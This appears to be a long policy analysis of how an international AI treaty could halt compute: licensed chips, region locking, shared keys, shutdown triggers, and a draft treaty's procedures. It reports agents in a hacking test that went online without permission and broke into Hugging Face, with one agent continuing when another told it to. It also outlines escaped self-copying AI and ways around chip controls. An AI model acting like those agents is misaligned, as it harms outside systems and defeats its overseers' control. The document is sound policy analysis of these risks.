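If inspectors prove that a data centre is breaking the rules, someone still has to stop it. Cutting its power works today, but only if the host government cooperates. The alternative is to make chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Governments would hesitate to buy such chips because the authority could use them to shut down a data centre against the host government's wishes.

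### Cutting the power

An order to close a monitored site goes through the host government to the operator, which has to shut down the machines and disconnect the batteries and generators that keep a large data centre running through a blackout. Inspectors stay to check that the chips remain off.

Cutting a site's power takes minutes once the operator cooperates, and most of the delay comes from deciding to give the order. But a host government that refuses can keep the site running. A power cut also leaves the model's weights intact on the disks, so the operator can restart the model later or move a copy to a site that the authority ordering the shutdown doesn't know about.

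### Chips that need a renewed licence

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies partly on offline licensing. It would work like this:

1. An authority decides how much computing a chip may do, or how long it may run, before it needs fresh approval.
2. A counter in the chip's circuits or firmware (its built-in software) uses up that allowance as the chip works.
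3. Before the allowance runs out, the operator asks for a new licence. The authority signs one digitally and sends it over a network or on a physical device.
4. The chip checks the signature and resets the counter.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down drastically.

To order a halt, the authority stops signing. It doesn't have to send the chips anything, so an operator can't avoid the halt by disconnecting them from the internet. Intel already sells a related technology that unlocks extra features on some of its processors after the customer has bought them.

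How fast a halt takes effect depends on the length of the licence. Suppose the authority orders one just after renewing 30-day licences for 10,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the chips could still perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or 26 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. To keep the chips below that limit, licences could last no more than 28 hours. For 100,000 chips, they could last less than three. But with licences that short, a fault at the licensing office would stop lawful work all over the world within hours. Limiting each chip's operations instead of its running time doesn't solve the problem, because an operator can split a large training run among many chips that each stay within their allowance.

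Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an expired chip falls back to 1% of its performance. A cluster of 100,000 expired H100s could still do the work of 1,000 at full performance, and would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days.

In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues thought that licensing through firmware could be ready within a year, but rated its resistance to tampering as low. Circuits are harder to alter than firmware. In a design by James Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of logic that the chip needs, so a cheat would have to defeat a great many blocks instead of one. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

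Another design, called FlexHEG, seals the chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that supervises it. If someone opens the box, the device can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take several years.

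All these designs fail if someone can forge a licence. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key or broke the signature method could keep any chip running. Petrie's design uses ECDSA, a common signature method, and fixes the authority's public key in the silicon, where nobody can replace it. That is dangerous if someone later breaks ECDSA, and outsiders can't tell whether it is affected by the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

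### Switching off chosen chips from a distance

With remote disabling, whoever holds the signing key could stop particular chips and leave the rest running. For example, they could refuse to renew the licences of chips smuggled into a forbidden country. Ansari also describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server can't exceed

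d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 km away. A cheat can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip signs with. Anyone who extracts it can answer from another machine near the server while the chip works somewhere else.

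A direct command to stop could shut down chips within seconds, but an operator who planned to cheat would disconnect them first so that they never received it. Reliable remote disabling therefore also needs a licence that expires, so that disconnected chips stop when it runs out. Neither method works on chips made without the mechanism.

### The same switch in a crisis

Whoever holds the key to an off-switch could disable the chips of a Chinese company even if it followed every rule. China would have to consider how the key-holder might act during a confrontation over Taiwan, when the Chinese armed forces, banks and hospitals might all depend on the chips. An American government would have the same worry about any switch that China could use. Ansari calls the power to disable chips remotely "a single point of geopolitical leverage" and considers this political objection more serious than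 the technical ones.

The fear that a rival would use the switch in a crisis could also undermine verification. A cautious government would want a reserve of chips without the switch, and inspectors who found the reserve could not easily tell whether it was a precaution or preparation for a secret training run.

Criminals and terrorists would have reason to attack the switch too. NVIDIA, which makes most of the world's AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that NVIDIA processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws that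 let people tamper with the system.

Nvidia was also protecting its sales, and it objected mainly to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. Governments could agree openly to an off-switch as part of a treaty, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want its design published so that everyone can examine it. Publication would help researchers find flaws, but if every chip used the same mechanism, an attacker who found one flaw that others had missed could stop a large part of the world's computing at once.

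### What happened to the H20 in China

Even a chip with no known off-switch can arouse these suspicions, as Nvidia's H20 did. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks".

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

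Despite the denial, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20 within weeks, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so fear of a hidden switch may not have been its only motive. But the warning was strongest where a remote shutdown would do the most damage, which suggests that the fear was at least partly real. Under a treaty, the same government would have to accept chips that openly contained a switch.

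### The American chip-tracking bill

The Chinese regulator was worried about the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in May 2025. It would make companies verify where their advanced chips are. They could do this through inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

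The bill made no progress until March 2026, when a House committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control bills. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 December.

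The industry appears to object to the bill more strongly in public than in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who helped write the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

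The proposed Chip Security Act provides that nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a control that makes a chip work only in certain places), but a company could still add one voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes this clause but overstates it, saying that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even a location check could make the chips less secure.

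Region locking needs a way to locate a chip and a way to stop it. A location check supplies only the first, but a Chinese official could reasonably worry that a later Congress would add the second. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's opposition to the three bills in July.

China responded more sharply in November, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a high risk that buyers there would divert the chips to China. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to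 protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

These complaints concern controls that the United States imposes alone to limit what China can buy. They don't show that China would refuse a switch it helped to design and control. But if the United States spends years developing chip tracking as a tool against China, it will be harder to present the same technology later as a neutral part of a treaty.

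### Sharing the keys

Governments could divide control of the switch so that no country could use it alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari reports that Belfield would also require all parties to approve large training runs cryptographically before they begin. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip's licence could need approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. Cryptographers know how to divide a signing key so that using it takes, say, at least three of five holders. But nobody has built a prototype that applies this to AI chips.

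If all five holders must sign every licence to keep chips running, any one of them can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. The chips could instead run until all five sign a shutdown order, but then any one holder could protect a violator by refusing.

A simple calculation shows what each rule gains and loses. Suppose that in a given crisis each holder has a 5% chance of trying to misuse the switch. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of supporting a justified halt. If the holders decide independently and a stop needs k of n holders, the chance that enough of them act is

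P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where p is each holder's chance of acting and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n.

| Who can order a stop | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a justified stop goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single key-holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 23% | More than 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 92% |
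| All five together | Less than 0.0001% | 59% |

Requiring signatures from three of five key-holders makes both misuse and failure to act when needed less likely than relying on a single key-holder. Beyond that, each additional required signature makes misuse less likely but failure to act more likely. The holders must also wait for the last required signature before they can act.

Real governments would not decide independently, though. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two of the five keys, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral country holds the last. If China is cheating and its side withholds both keys, the other three countries must all sign, and the chance of a justified stop falls from 99% to 73%. If the American side wants to misuse the switch, it needs only the neutral country's key, so the chance of a wrongful stop is back to 5%. The neutral country would hold most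 of the power, and both sides would have reason to bribe or threaten it. If American allies held three keys, the quorum would not protect China at all.

The chips could also stop by accident if key holders fail to sign on time. Suppose licences last a week and each holder signs on time 99% of the time. If every licence needs all five signatures, there is a 93% chance that the chips will stop by accident at least once in a year. If any three of the five are enough, the chance is about one in 2,000. Ansari's list of unsolved problems includes what to do about a holder who doesn't respond, who chooses the holders, and how they protect their keys.

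Sharing the keys to the official switch also would not address the suspicion that a chip contains a second, secret one. China suspected the H20 chip of having a hidden switch.

### Copies beyond the switch

A chip switch can't recall a model that people have already copied. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in, and neither Moonshot nor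 the Chinese government can take the weights back. A halt could still keep licensed data centres from running the model, which would limit how many copies could run at once.

Stolen weights pose the same problem, except that the authority may not know who has them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a partial defence called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that only authorised chips can run the model. They cite an estimate that developing it would take one to five years. Model locking would not stop the laboratory that trained a model from misusing it, and it could not protect models that companies have already trained without it.

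An AI that had escaped and was copying itself would be even harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet addresses to find the machines it runs on. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could also check that their customers are human, so that the AI could not easily rent computers or earn money. Barnett and colleagues think finding every copy might be practically impossible if the AI had spread to ordinary computers.

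Older hardware also limits what an off-switch could control. Companies have already bought roughly 20 million AI chips without one, and Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. If every new chip had a switch, the old ones would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but they could still do as much as they can today. Owners could install licensing firmware on some of them, but an owner who intended to cheat would have good reason to remove it.

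### What a shutdown would cost

A worldwide shutdown would affect more than a billion people, since OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, Fortune reported, so each week of a full shutdown would cost it nearly $1 billion in sales. The losses to its customers could be larger, especially for businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI and no longer have the staff to do it by hand. Customers could switch to other models when the US government cut off two Anthropic models in June, but they could not do so in a general halt.

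A switch that does a lot of damage when used is also a weak deterrent. Leaders would want stronger evidence before using it and might wait until the danger was obvious, which could be too late. A state thinking of cheating would know this. Leaders would be more willing to use a switch that did less damage, so the threat to use it would be more believable.

### Stopping training but not inference

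Governments could reduce the cost by halting the training of new models while people go on using the existing ones. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* describes such a pause, which would begin without special hardware. The US government would ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It would then press other countries to do the same, and could lift the pause if they refused.

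A more enforceable version would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. In the earlier example, a connection of 10 megabytes per second needed 28 hours to send one update to a model with a trillion parameters. But Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 28 hours to about 17 minutes. Ansari adds that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently would be harder to get around. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of these chips as middling, meaning they still need significant work.

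Training and inference are also getting harder to separate. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time on inference, producing answers for the developer to score. Halting only training makes more sense as a precaution than as a response to an emergency, because automated research and models already in use both depend on inference.

Barnett and colleagues describe an even gentler measure, which is to stop making new AI chips. Everyone could keep using the chips they had, and no country would hold an off-switch for another's computers. Rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that the factories were idle. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues thought this might delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough, even without controls on existing chips. Every chip companies have installed since has made the measure less effective.

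## Who would give the order, and who would enforce it?

Any shutdown scheme needs someone to decide that the evidence justifies a shutdown, and someone to act if the owner refuses. In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to make that decision about its own agents, which broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. An international authority would know less than OpenAI did, and the accused country might be one of its most powerful members.

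### What OpenAI knew before it stopped the tests

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account of the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
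| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide to let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds before resuming the tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
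| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know what the other team had seen in May. They repaired the service without understanding the cause, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the company's employees were unaware of the attack for several days.

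Outsiders were less able to order a stop. For four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, even OpenAI had not traced it to its own agents, so a government would probably not have known which company to call. It is also unclear what law a government could have used. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Those controls concerned who could use a model, whereas OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test.

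OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That would have given the company enough time to act, but probably not an international council.

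### What should trigger an order?

A law triggered only by serious harm will produce few false alarms, but it may be triggered too late. California's AI safety law requires companies to report some incidents, but state officials said the July attack did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with an earlier trigger. The government could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The secretary of homeland security would give the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce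 Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The company would confirm that it had complied, and the Department of Homeland Security would check this through audits, remote data or inspections, according to the bill's text (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

A company that defied a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, Roll Call reports. That is about 15% of OpenAI's daily revenue at its November rate of $50 billion a year, so a company with a valuable enough model might prefer to pay. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) also raises the concern that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

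The bill would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI started stopping the tests a day before it understood what its agents had done. Courts are even slower, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its failures to contain its models only in November, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). A lawsuit four months later can't stop an incident, though it may make companies more careful.

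### Ten innocent sites a month

An authority that acts on early warning signs will often be wrong. Suppose it monitors 1,000 sites, and each innocent site has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. About ten innocent sites will then be flagged every month. Now suppose that one site really is cheating and the alarm has a 90% chance of catching it. The chance that any particular flagged site is the guilty one is only

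0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

If every alarm shut a site down automatically, each innocent site would have an 11% chance each year of being closed at least once. The authority would close about 11 innocent sites for every guilty one it caught. That ratio is reasonable if the guilty site might cause a catastrophe, but high if the guilty site belongs to a company that slightly exceeded a compute threshold.

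A second check helps a lot if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the table, the second check is also assumed to catch 90% of violations.

| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that often fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an innocent site fails the second check after failing the first | – | 1% | 30% |
| Innocent sites flagged each month | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Chance of catching the guilty site | 90% | 81% | 81% |
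| Chance that a flagged site is guilty | 8% | 89% | 21% |

The case in the last column is a real possibility, since an unusual but lawful workload could produce unreliable results on both a power meter and a test that reruns the work.

The length of the shutdown matters as much as the accuracy of the alarm. If all sites were the same size, wrongly closing ten of them for a month would lose the world 1% of its monitored computing, while closing them for a day would lose 0.03%. An authority could therefore pause a site automatically for a day while inspectors ran a second check, and require a human decision for anything longer. A rival that learned how to set off the alarm could still keep interrupting a competitor's work, and a site might restart before anyone understood the problem, as OpenAI's did on 8 July.

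### A suspected violation under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out each step from suspecting a violation to punishing it. The United States and China would lead the coalition through its Executive Council. Under the Council, a technical body would set inspection standards, keep the register of chips and coordinate the inspectors, many of whom the two governments would supply. This body would have to share everything it learns with both governments. A training run between the two compute thresholds would need written approval from inspectors representing each country, so either country could block a run in the other.

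Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect that China has a hidden cluster. The case could stall at every step:

1. **Evidence.** The United States notifies China and the Council of its concern. It may have to choose between making a vague accusation and exposing a spy.
2. **Reply.** China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It can use that time to move chips or erase records.
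3. **Inspection.** If the answer is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. The Council must agree unanimously, so China can refuse. If it agrees, it has 24 hours to open the site, to inspectors whom both countries have approved.
4. **Decision.** The Council also needs consensus to find a violation, so China would vote on its own guilt.
5. **Shutdown.** The technical body can order a pause in a declared training run that shows worrying results, but either Council member can veto its decisions.
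6. **Penalty.** The Council may demand extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions, again only by consensus.
7. **Restart.** A halted run above the thresholds needs the technical body's approval to resume. A rival gains from every week of delay and could veto the approval.

If the United States waited the full five days for an answer and another day for access, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the meantime, five times the draft's limit. The United States could ask for an inspection sooner, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the 1,000 sites in the earlier example were split evenly between the two countries, each country would have about 60 false alarms a year, and the authority would have to settle most of them without a challenge inspection.

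The Council therefore can't act against the United States or China without that country's consent. To get around this, the draft lets any member take "protective actions" on its own if it has credible evidence of a serious violation. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that countries will wait for a ruling before acting, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

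The procedure is still useful when the accused government has a veto, because its rival will see it block the inspection and can take the refusal as a warning and prepare to resume its own work. Against a smaller country, the two leading members can use the whole procedure as long as they agree.

### Should the accused have a veto?

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has no veto. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected to represent different regions. A majority can approve an inspection, so eight members could send inspectors into China or the United States over that country's objection.

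Governments could also leave the decision to technical experts, or to a commission of officials from two countries. Each arrangement has a different weakness:

| Who decides | Speed | Legitimacy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers with vetoes | Fast if they agree, otherwise no decision | Weak in countries without a vote | Each can protect itself and its friends |
| Majority of a larger council | Days, and no single country can block it | Stronger in small countries, weak in a great power that loses the vote | Powerful countries can buy votes with aid or trade |
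| Expert body | Hours | Strong on technical facts, weak on decisions that could lead to war | Experts may depend on the companies or governments they judge |
| Commission of two governments | Fast for clearing up misunderstandings, but it can't overrule either side | Strong between the two, weak elsewhere | The two can overlook each other's violations |

In theory, a majority vote is the best option because it ends the deadlock, but the countries that matter most are the least likely to accept it. The same disagreement over the veto arose in 1946 over the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A commission of two governments would require the least from the countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues note that the main American-Soviet missile treaties left verification to the two parties, but those treaties did not also have to control companies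 in dozens of other countries.

Experts could be allowed to order a one-day pause, which has to happen quickly and does little damage if they are wrong. Longer closures and sanctions would need political approval, because governments have to bear the consequences. The pause would give inspectors a day to collect evidence before anyone could use a veto, though the most serious decisions could still be vetoed.

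Whoever decides would also hold information and powers that a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely soon. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, safeguards that would be sensible even if Scher and colleagues are wrong about the timing.

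### Changing the rules faster than a treaty

An AI treaty would go out of date quickly. The draft calls for a review conference every three years. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, as in the estimate discussed earlier, then three years later a model trained with just enough computing to reach a fixed threshold would be as capable as one trained with 216 times as much at the start. The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow these gains.

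Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This power is best suited to a sudden breakthrough, because steady sixfold yearly improvement adds only about 16% in 30 days. As an example of a breakthrough, they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

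On the thirtieth day, either country regains its veto, because it could let the emergency limit lapse. In the version in If Anyone Builds It, the council tries for consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. Both versions make the main text harder to change than the numbers. One requires the council's consensus for an amendment, and the other lets a single country defeat an amendment by objecting. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it also makes the limits hard to loosen under commercial pressure.

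Negotiators could avoid many of these votes by writing a schedule into the treaty. The threshold might fall by a set proportion every quarter unless the Council agreed to stop it, so a deadlock would leave the stricter rule in force. Companies would also know the limits in advance, whereas an emergency change could make a training run illegal halfway through. The schedule could still be wrong, and a country that thought it too strict might leave the treaty.

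### From sanctions to airstrikes

If a country or company persists, the draft's members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Protective actions would follow, or come sooner in an emergency. They include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. The acting state must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended.

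One objection is that a strike on a data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that force is a last resort, that states already use force this way, and that a written rule makes both the threat and its limits clearer. Their treaty would also commit members not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage described earlier, but with agreed thresholds instead of unclear red lines.

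The precedents are the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. Attacking China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and a government under attack would be unlikely to agree that the strike was proper. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it needs consensus to condemn one, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack.

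The threat of force is therefore most believable against countries that could not easily retaliate. Between the two leading powers, the stronger deterrent is probably that each would resume its own AI development if it caught the other cheating in time.

### Countries that stay out

A treaty between the United States and China alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join once those two have, for security and for access to AI for permitted uses. Those that still refuse would face sanctions. Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips or the machines that make them, and the rules on protective actions would apply to them too.

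This answer is strongest while a few allied countries control chip production, since a country without chips can't easily train a frontier model. It is weaker for countries that already have large clusters, and it would weaken further if training needed less computing. The draft also relies on chip factories in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

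Leaving would be almost as hard as staying out. A member must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. It could still face protective actions afterwards. These terms remove most of the advantage of leaving, but they also weaken the reassurance that a right to withdraw usually gives a hesitant government, because leaving would mean promising to give up frontier AI for good.

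### Agreements that ask for less

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and each company's security and management, and the network of government institutes mentioned earlier could order a pause. Large training runs could go ahead until the institutes found a reason to stop them, whereas the MIRI draft bans such runs until developers can show that they are safe.

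Governments would find the conditional treaty easier to sign because it requires little of them at first. But it depends much more on tests that can't yet show a model is safe, and on institutes that work for the governments they might have to overrule. If the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a model, the network would face the same deadlock as MIRI's Council. Scher and colleagues also want to start with small measures that build confidence and transparency, but they would work towards a halt whether or not a test had found a dangerous model.

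A coalition of democracies could start without China. Amodei's second step is a version of this, with common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries. The members would trust each other more, and they control most of the supply of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues object that if only cautious developers stop, the others carry on and soon catch up. A coalition could delay that with tighter chip controls, but China would then have more reason to see the standards as a tool for holding it back. The coalition is better suited to testing rules and inspection methods than to a long halt.

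### Could AI systems enforce a treaty themselves?

Treaty-following AI would refuse instructions that broke a designated treaty, even from the government or company that owned it. A state could use such systems to make its promise to comply more believable. If AI agents did most of its AI research and all of them refused to work on a banned training run, the state would find it harder to cheat. The refusal would also come before the violation, rather than after an inspection.

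A rival would still have to confirm that the state was using the approved agents, that nobody had retrained them and that no others were running elsewhere. This approach could simplify part of the inspectors' work, because checking which model a declared cluster is running may be easier than judging everything the cluster does. It would not stop a cheating state from running an unrestricted model on hidden chips. The countries would also have to agree on how the agents should interpret an ambiguous clause and who could correct them.

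Inspectors would then need evidence that the agents reliably obeyed the treaty. The July incident is discouraging because, by OpenAI's account, one agent recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents in the same tests refused to take part. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. An owner who wanted to cheat could remove those controls, so a rival would have to verify the whole system the model ran in.

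## Have comparable obstacles been overcome before?

Governments faced many of the same obstacles when they tried to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Five of those attempts show what rivals have been willing to let each other see, and what happened when one of them cheated or lost interest. They can't provide a success rate for AI, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample and the same two superpowers dominate most of them. The record also leaves out any violations that nobody discovered, and it is arguable which attempts count as successes, since one treaty worked for a decade and then collapsed.

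### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling them to a United Nations commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would make inspection simpler, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. Proposals to reserve the largest AI training runs for a joint international laboratory have the same advantage.

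Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto over punishing violators. He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time for a long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order. His plan called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported in a telegram (Smith, 1946). Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not making them.

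On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report of the vote in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records Gromyko's objection that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The Americans had also hurt their own case by being unwilling to compromise much, and Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were privately unhappy about this.

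Documents from Stalin's papers suggest that a compromise on the veto would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies placed within the Security Council system. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union was behind and meant to catch up, whatever the procedure for punishing violators. An AI treaty that froze the present order while one country was clearly ahead would give the other the same motive to catch up.

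### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Under the treaty's safeguards, each of these countries declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it and monitor the places that hold it.

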